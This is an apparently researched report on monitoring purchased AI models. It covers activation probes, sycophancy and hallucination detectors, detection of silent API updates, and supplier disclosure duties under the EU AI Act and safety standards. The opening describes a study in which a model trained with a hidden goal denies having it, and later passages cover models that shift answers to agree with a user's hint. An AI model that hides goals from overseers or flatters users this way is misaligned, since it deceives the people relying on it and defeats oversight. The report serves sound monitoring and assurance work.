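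Another of their experiments used two models, one trained to have a hidden goal and one without it. Both denied having the goal in the same words, so no text monitor could tell the denials apart. A probe, which reads a model's internal activations, caught 94 percent of the lies and flagged 3 percent of the honest denials. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the results of earlier comparisons of probes and text monitors as mixed, and another team had found probes ineffective in a similar test with hidden goals.

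A monitor that reads activations doesn't always have to watch the model as it answers. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) studied models that change their answer to agree with a hint from the user. The monitors had to detect whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Some read the model's original computations, and others read what the same model computed when the researchers fed it an altered copy of the conversation. The table shows the range of AUROCs across four open-weight models.

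| What the monitor used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The original computations | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| The same words, repackaged as one message | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| A paraphrase of the conversation | 0.87 to 0.91 |
| Only the probabilities of the two possible answers | 0.92 to 0.96 |

The original computations gave an advantage of at most 0.014 over the best altered copy. An exact copy of the conversation gave almost the same results as the original computations. An investigator who has the weights and a complete transcript can therefore run a monitor long after the event without stored activations.

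A customer whose interface returns token probabilities can use the method in the last row. If the model only slightly prefers the hinted answer, the hint probably changed its answer. But each question had just two possible answers, each one token long, so the method may not work for longer answers. It was also less reliable on questions where a small change in wording altered how the model would have answered without the hint. Its AUROC on those questions was up to 0.275 lower than on the rest.

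### Factual errors

For factual errors, a monitor can use the model's uncertainty. The cheapest measures use the probabilities of the tokens in a single answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses two of them as baselines. Token entropy is high when the model considered many possible next tokens, and perplexity is high when it gave low probabilities to the tokens it chose. For an answer of *n* tokens with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$,

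$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\Big)$$

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 have a perplexity of 2.4, and three certain tokens have a perplexity of 1.

A low probability can also mean that the model has split the probability among several wordings of the same answer. Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.3, "In 1932" 0.2 and "It opened in 1932" 0.1. No single wording has a probability above 0.3, but together they give the year 1932 a probability of at least 0.6.

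Semantic entropy corrects for this by comparing meanings. The monitor asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "It opened in May 1932" implies "It opened in 1932", but not the reverse, so these two would go in different groups. If a share $q_k$ of the answers falls in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

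$$H=-\sum_k q_k\ln q_k$$

Suppose five attempts at the bridge question produce these answers:

| Answer | Group |
|---|---|
| "1932" | A |
| "In 1932" | A |
| "It opened in 1932" | A |
| "1930" | B |
| "It was 1934" | C |

The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so *H* is 0.95, on a scale from 0 if all five answers agree to 1.61 if they all differ. A monitor that compared only the wording would find five different answers here and give 1.61. If all five answers had been "1930", *H* would be 0 and the monitor would accept the error.

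A customer who receives only text can calculate this by counting answers, as above. Other versions weight each answer by its probability, which requires token probabilities. Either way, the monitor has to run the model several times and compare the answers. The repeated runs take substantial computation, according to *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026).

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors of factual errors on 17 datasets, using the same answers for every detector. The table shows AUROCs for six of them and names the model that produced the answers. SelfCheckGPT checks whether other sampled answers contradict the main one. SAPLMA and MIND are small classifiers trained on activations.

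| Detector | Needs | Questions, Llama 8B | Questions, Qwen 14B | Summaries, Llama 3B | Multilingual, Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text, several answers | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities, several answers | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
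| SAPLMA | Activations | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| MIND | Activations | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Detectors that read activations gave the best results on ordinary questions. On summaries by the smallest model, SelfCheckGPT beat every detector that used probabilities or activations. Averaged over all tasks for that model, detectors that used text, token probabilities and activations scored almost the same, at 0.661, 0.665 and 0.659. Averages varied much more within a group, ranging from 0.57 to 0.75 among detectors that read activations. Among detectors that used only text, asking the model how confident it was generally worked less well than comparing several answers. Perplexity did better than semantic entropy in all four columns and took a fraction of the computation.

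SAPLMA's lead in the benchmark may come partly from its training on labelled answers from each dataset, since SelfCheckGPT, perplexity and semantic entropy needed no training. None of the more than 500 task-level AUROCs is below 0.5, though many are close to it, and detectors with no real skill should fall below 0.5 about half the time. This suggests that someone used the correct answers to decide whether a high or a low score should count as suspicious, which would inflate the weakest detectors' AUROCs. The main results also omit false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold, which a customer would need to estimate how many correct answers it would lose.

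### When the model changes without notice

Any threshold depends on the model that produced the scores. Suppose a customer labels 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and 100 wrong, and rejects every answer with an average token probability below 0.8. This rejects 45 right answers and 60 wrong ones. The provider then updates the model, which becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. The same threshold might now reject 9 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The share of errors missed has doubled from 40 to 80 percent, but the customer notices only that rejections have fallen from 105 to 29, which looks like an improvement.

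Updating a language model affects the three types of monitor differently. The developer has to retest and perhaps retrain a probe, or any other monitor that reads activations. Uncertainty measures need a new threshold. A text classifier depends less on the model because it reads ordinary language, but its threshold still reflects the old model's style and typical mistakes.

Someone who runs an open-weight model can confirm that its files haven't changed, but a customer who uses a model through an API has to infer this from its responses. Many providers offer endpoints tied to a named version, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes that third parties rarely check these endpoints for changes, because most methods compare large numbers of answers and cost too much to run regularly.

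Its own method uses log-probabilities instead. The customer sends the same short prompt several times, records the log-probabilities and repeats this later. Suppose the model's first token is always "Yes", with log-probabilities of −0.105, −0.104 and −0.106 before a change and −0.121, −0.120 and −0.122 after it. The text is identical, but the log-probabilities have clearly fallen. Log-probabilities vary a little even when nothing has changed, so the customer needs repeated measurements and a statistical test. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning.

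*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) considers customers who receive only text from the model. It frames the problem as testing whether the model's parameters have changed. The changes it considers include fine-tuning, storing the weights at lower precision, and rewriting the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model). Prompts for which the model's top answers are almost equally likely are useful for such a test. For example, a model asked to choose heads or tails might output "heads" 52 times out of 100 one month and 71 times the next. If the model had not changed, a difference this large would occur less than 1 percent of the time. A customer who ran this test every day with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would get three or four false alarms a year, but combining several prompts can make the test more reliable.

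These tests detect that a model has changed, but not whether the monitor still works. A rewritten system prompt might change the tone of every answer without affecting the errors, while a small round of fine-tuning might change only the answers to the medical questions a particular customer cares about. After an alarm, the customer has to label a new sample of answers and count how many errors the monitor catches.

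## What do suppliers have to disclose, and what else could they provide?

A customer might use log-probabilities to find out whether a model has changed, but the supplier already knows this and would reveal very little by announcing an update. Suppliers have stronger reasons to keep other information secret, though a monitor often needs much less than the weights or the raw training data.

### Why suppliers withhold information

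Suppliers most commonly withhold information to protect trade secrets. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) lists source code, internal documentation and model weights among the assets they want to protect. Few of the monitors in the earlier sections need any of these while they run. Suppliers may also treat performance figures as sensitive because competitors could use them, according to Schnurr, though a buyer with labelled data can measure performance itself.

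Suppliers also worry that customers will copy a model through its outputs. A competitor can train a surrogate on the model's answers, and detailed scores make this easier. Scores can also reveal the model's design. Suppose a language model computes 100,000 logits, one for each token, from 4,096 activations. Every list of logits is then a mixture of the same 4,096 patterns, so someone who collects enough complete lists can work out the number of activations. This risk is much smaller for an image classifier with ten classes and 512 activations, because no one can work out the number of activations from lists of only ten logits.

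A supplier could return the energy score instead of the logits, but to keep the logits hidden it would also have to withhold some of the probabilities. Otherwise, a customer can recover the logits by subtracting the energy from the logarithm of each probability.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold medical images, but the risk of releasing statistics depends on which ones. Each vector in a nearest-neighbour monitor comes from a single image, and so from a single patient. Each limit of a box is also one image's activation. A mean over 5,000 images reveals far less, since changing one image's activation from 0 to 10 moves the mean by only 0.002. But if a class has only two images, anyone who knows the activations of one can work out the other's from the mean. To reduce these risks, a supplier can merge small classes and publish percentiles instead of extremes, although the narrower boxes will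 then reject some correct answers.

Security is a reason to keep information about a monitor confidential, but not necessarily from buyers. An attacker with a copy of the monitor could keep altering an image offline until the monitor accepted it. A supplier can reduce this risk by giving the ranges to buyers under a confidentiality agreement instead of publishing them.

Answering requests also costs money. Schnurr warns that suppliers with many customers could receive many broad or speculative requests, and that some might stop selling to makers of high-risk systems. Statistics for a monitor should be cheaper to provide than individual answers, because the supplier computes them once per version. The direct supplier may also lack full information about the model if another company made it. Schnurr gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which uses a model from OpenAI.

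*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a statement by five radiology societies, also weighs transparency against privacy, proprietary information and the risk of attack. The societies suggest that an opaque model may need stronger evidence of performance, such as tests at several hospitals. That evidence helps a hospital choose a product, but it doesn't let a monitor identify which scans the product will get wrong. The societies also recommend monitoring for declining accuracy after purchase.

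### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act distinguishes between the provider, which puts an AI system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that buys a finished system is a deployer, but a manufacturer that builds a purchased model into its own system is normally the provider of that system. Most of the relevant duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that analyses job applications.

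The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The table shows the current dates, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

| Provision | Information it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Instructions from the provider to the deployer | 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act; 2 August 2028 for AI in products under existing EU safety law |
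| Article 25 | Information from suppliers to the provider of a high-risk system | The same dates |
| Article 53 | Documentation and a public training summary for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 72 | Performance data that the provider collects after sale | Formally 2 August 2026 |

In December 2026, buyers therefore can't yet rely on Articles 13 and 25. Even once the rules start to apply, a high-risk system already on the market will be covered only if its design later changes significantly, according to the transitional provisions reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

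The European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. The instructions must also describe necessary maintenance, including software updates, and any changes the provider had planned at the time of the original assessment. A buyer could use the accuracy information to build an ODD monitor. If the instructions report lower accuracy on scans with slices thicker than 5 millimetres, the monitor can read the slice thickness from each file and flag scans above that limit.

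Article 13 might not give a buyer enough information to build an input monitor based on the training data. It requires input specifications "or any other relevant information" about the datasets, and only "when appropriate", so a provider could argue that stating a minimum image resolution is enough. Nothing on the article's list of disclosures requires activations, logits or confidence scores.

Under *Article 25* of the EU AI Act, a manufacturer that integrates someone else's model must have a written agreement with the supplier. The agreement specifies the information, technical access and other help the manufacturer needs to comply with the Act, based on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

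Whether the manufacturer could demand activations depends on what counts as necessary. Schnurr argues that a supplier must at least provide relevant information that the manufacturer can't reasonably obtain itself. This would include activations, but not how accuracy varies with confidence, which the manufacturer can measure. Schnurr also suggests that a manufacturer should be able to ask for more when a component has a greater influence on the system's risks. The buyer of a pedestrian detector could then ask for more than the buyer of a car's navigation voice. But a supplier could reply that activations aren't necessary, since monitors that use them don't always perform better than those that don't.

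Another part of Article 25 is more specific and applies when a company changes the purpose of an existing AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give "targeted technical access", including for testing and validation. The new provider can turn known failure modes into monitor rules. It could also use the testing access to choose thresholds, but the text doesn't require the original provider to give access to internal values on every input afterwards. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk.

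Schnurr similarly recommends limiting component suppliers' duties to direct contracts concerning the high-risk system. A manufacturer would then ask its immediate supplier for information, and that supplier would ask the company before it in the chain. This is practical when a manufacturer doesn't know who made every component. But a request for activations may have to pass through a company that has no access to them, and Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25 specifies little about duties further up the chain. The research programme behind the paper received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, although the paper presents its conclusions as Schnurr's own.

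The rules for general-purpose models already apply, though models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers to give companies that build on a model documentation of its capabilities and limitations, and to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models don't have to supply the documentation unless their models pose systemic risks, but they must still publish the summary. A summary might help a buyer choose a public dataset as a substitute for the training data, but it doesn't replace a sample of that data.

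The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers, but the article doesn't require the provider to send them its analysis. The duty has little practical effect yet because the requirements that providers have to check their systems against don't apply until 2027 or 2028, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue its guidance on monitoring plans.

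The Act requires providers to keep the logs they control, but Schnurr points out that a company using a model through an API typically cannot access the logs on the model's side. The company can still record its own requests and the model's answers, which is enough to apply rules about which answers are plausible and to test whether the answers have changed.

### Aircraft, cars and clinical software

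The AI Act leaves most requirements for cars and aircraft to separate safety legislation. In its concept paper for aviation, EASA asks for checks on a system's inputs and outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* argues that EASA also calls for monitoring the system's "situation representation", and interprets this as the network's internal features. But the objectives it cites are labelled HF, for human factors, so EASA may have meant what a system shares with its crew.

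On either reading, the objectives apply to the company seeking approval. An aircraft maker could build an ODD monitor from a supplier's stated operating conditions and check the outputs itself. If EASA expects monitoring of internal features, the aircraft maker would have to obtain the activations by contract or choose another supplier.

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, requires customers and suppliers to agree on who does which work and which documents they exchange. Such an agreement could include activation ranges, but the standard was not written with neural networks in mind. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2024) report in *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* that the practitioners they interviewed found little guidance on monitors in safety standards. The interviews took place before ISO published ISO/PAS 8800,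 a specification for AI in road vehicles, in December 2024.

Heyn and colleagues also give an example of a data requirement that can become a monitor. If the specification states a minimum image brightness for recognising an object, a car maker needs only that number from the supplier to check whether each image is bright enough.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. A hospital could use that information to write rules, such as one that checks that a kidney test is recent if a recommendation depends on it. The Act itself excludes software that analyses medical images, so that exclusion still applies after the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026.

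A separate federal rule from 2024 required developers of certified health-record software to show users details of the predictive tools they supply, including information about the training data. In December 2025, the government proposed removing these requirements, so buyers may not receive these details. The details could support a monitor that checks a patient's age or other recorded characteristics, but not one that reads the model's activations.

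### Treating a model as software of unknown provenance

Makers of medical devices already have a procedure for components they didn't develop, such as operating systems. The standard IEC 62304 calls these components software of unknown provenance (SOUP). *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues, 2021) proposes applying the same procedure to bought-in models.

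Under the standard, the device maker:

1. specifies what the component must do, how well, and on what hardware;
2. plans how to integrate it, test it and manage its risks;
3. checks the faults its developer publishes and decides whether they affect the device's safety;
4. assesses the risks of each change to the component;
5. keeps a register of all such components.

Stirbu and colleagues recommend also documenting a model's input data, algorithm design and output decisions. If a validation dataset is available, they recommend using it to test whether the device maker has integrated the model correctly.

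The procedure suits closed models because it assumes the buyer doesn't know how the component was developed. Steps 3 and 4 are particularly useful for monitoring. The device maker could turn a published fault, such as "misses small haemorrhages when the patient moves", into a rule that flags blurred scans. Each time a change is assessed, the maker can also recheck the monitor's thresholds.

But a list of faults is less informative for a model than for ordinary software. A programmer can often describe the exact conditions that trigger a bug, but when a classifier is wrong on 2 percent of images, there may be no shorter way to describe those images than to list them. The buyer therefore still needs a monitor to detect errors that nobody has described.

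The buyer's control over changes to a model also depends on how it integrates the model. Stirbu and colleagues treat a model as SOUP whether it is a software library, an online service or a file that the device loads while running. A device maker can keep using the same version of a library or file for as long as it likes, but it can't assess an update to an online service that the provider doesn't announce.

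Stirbu and colleagues also note that someone must confirm that a monitor is compatible with the model it watches, which may require the training data and the model itself. Both are needed for a monitor built from the model's activations on its training data, but not for every monitor. The Stanford researchers evaluated their five-network monitor with labelled scans and a closed product's answers. The proposal by Stirbu and colleagues is a short paper without a trial on a real device, so it doesn't show how much work the procedure would take or how many errors it would prevent.

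### Arrangements between open and closed

The simplest compromise is for the supplier to build the monitor and deliver it with the product. The supplier can use its training data, activations and gradients without revealing them, and the buyer receives only an alarm or a score. The buyer has to trust that the supplier tested the monitor fairly, but the supplier has an incentive to avoid alarms that make its product look unreliable.

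Buyers can check a supplier's figures against labelled local data, but errors may be too rare for a precise result. Suppose the supplier says the monitor catches 60 percent of errors. The buyer labels 1,000 outputs and finds 20 errors, of which the monitor caught 8. If the supplier's figure were right, the monitor would still catch 8 or fewer of 20 errors about 6 percent of the time.

Published activation ranges let the buyer run the monitor and choose how to respond to its alarms, but only if the buyer also has access to the activations for each new input. The buyer can use statistics of the training images without that access. A supplier could release limits on image properties, as in the second runway monitor. It could also run its training images through a public model and release the mean and covariance of the resulting activations. The buyer would run each new image through the same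 public model and compute the Mahalanobis distance. This would show whether the image was unfamiliar, but not whether the supplier's model had made an error on it. With either kind of statistics, the buyer has to trust the supplier that they describe the data or model version in use.

Read-only access to a model's internal values would let the buyer build its own monitor and rebuild it after an update. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let outside evaluators analyse a model's internals without receiving its weights. Their safeguards include logs of each user's actions and accounts that expire automatically. Such accounts suit an evaluation that lasts a few weeks, but a runtime monitor needs access for as long as the system operates.

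Sending activations to the customer can also require too much data. At two bytes per activation, the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reads about 377 kilobytes per token, or 188 megabytes for a 500-token answer. The customer could more practically send its probe to the provider, which would run it beside the model and return one score. The provider would have to limit the number of probes, because a customer could read a single activation by giving it a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0. With enough such probes, the customer could reconstruct the whole layer. Returning only "alarm" or "no alarm" would reveal less.

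An independent party could examine information that the supplier won't give to its customers. Schnurr suggests this for details of data sourcing, internal procedures and security weaknesses. That party might also confirm that the supplier fitted the monitor to the current model and measured its false alarms on suitable data. Article 25 doesn't give this a separate legal basis, but Schnurr thinks contracts could allow for it. Sending the information to a regulator instead would be a bigger change, because under the Act the supplier's help goes to the manufacturer.

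The buyer then has to trust the third party's competence and independence, and needs proof that the version examined is the one in use. Charnock and colleagues mention secure enclaves, protected computing environments where an outsider can run tests without seeing the model or data. They expect that these tools will have to become more efficient before companies can use them reliably on a large scale. They also note that an evaluator who works for several AI companies could inadvertently carry knowledge from one to another.

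Notice of updates reveals the least and helps with every kind of monitor. Schnurr recommends that suppliers send it without being asked, because a buyer doesn't know when to request it. Notice is most useful if it comes before the change and the old version remains available for a while. The buyer can then run both versions on the same labelled inputs and set a new threshold before switching. If only "significant" changes are announced, the buyer has to trust the supplier's judgement of what is significant. A change that hardly affects average accuracy might still move the activations outside their old ranges.

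### What each disclosure makes possible

The last column shows whether the AI Act explicitly requires the disclosure. The parties can include any of these items in an agreement under Article 25.

| What the supplier provides | Monitor this makes possible | What the buyer also needs | Explicit duty under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions and input specifications | ODD rules, such as limits on altitude or slice thickness | Measurements of those conditions | Partly, in instructions for high-risk systems |
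| Known failure modes | Rules that flag the conditions in which the model fails | A way to recognise those conditions | Yes, when a new provider makes an existing system high-risk, with exceptions |
| Summary of training content | None directly, but helps in choosing data for an autoencoder | A similar public dataset | Yes, for general-purpose models |
| Statistics of training images | Limits on image properties, or Mahalanobis distances in a public model | Each new image, and the public model if used | No |
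| Final answers only | Rules about plausible answers, comparison with the buyer's own networks | Domain knowledge, or labelled data to train the networks | Not applicable, since every product returns them |
| Confidence scores | Thresholds, and KS(conf) for batches | Local data recorded in normal conditions | No |
| Logits | Energy score | Familiar inputs for the threshold | No |
| Activation ranges without activations | None | Activations for every input | No |
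| Activations without ranges | Boxes, Mahalanobis distances, nearest neighbours or probes | Local reference data, with labels for most methods | No |
| Activations and their ranges | A box monitor that is ready to use | Labelled local data to check its error rates | No |
| An alarm score | The supplier's own monitor | Labelled outputs to check it, or an independent assessor | No |
| Notice of updates | None directly, but shows when to recheck any monitor | A new labelled sample | Partly, for changes planned at the original assessment |
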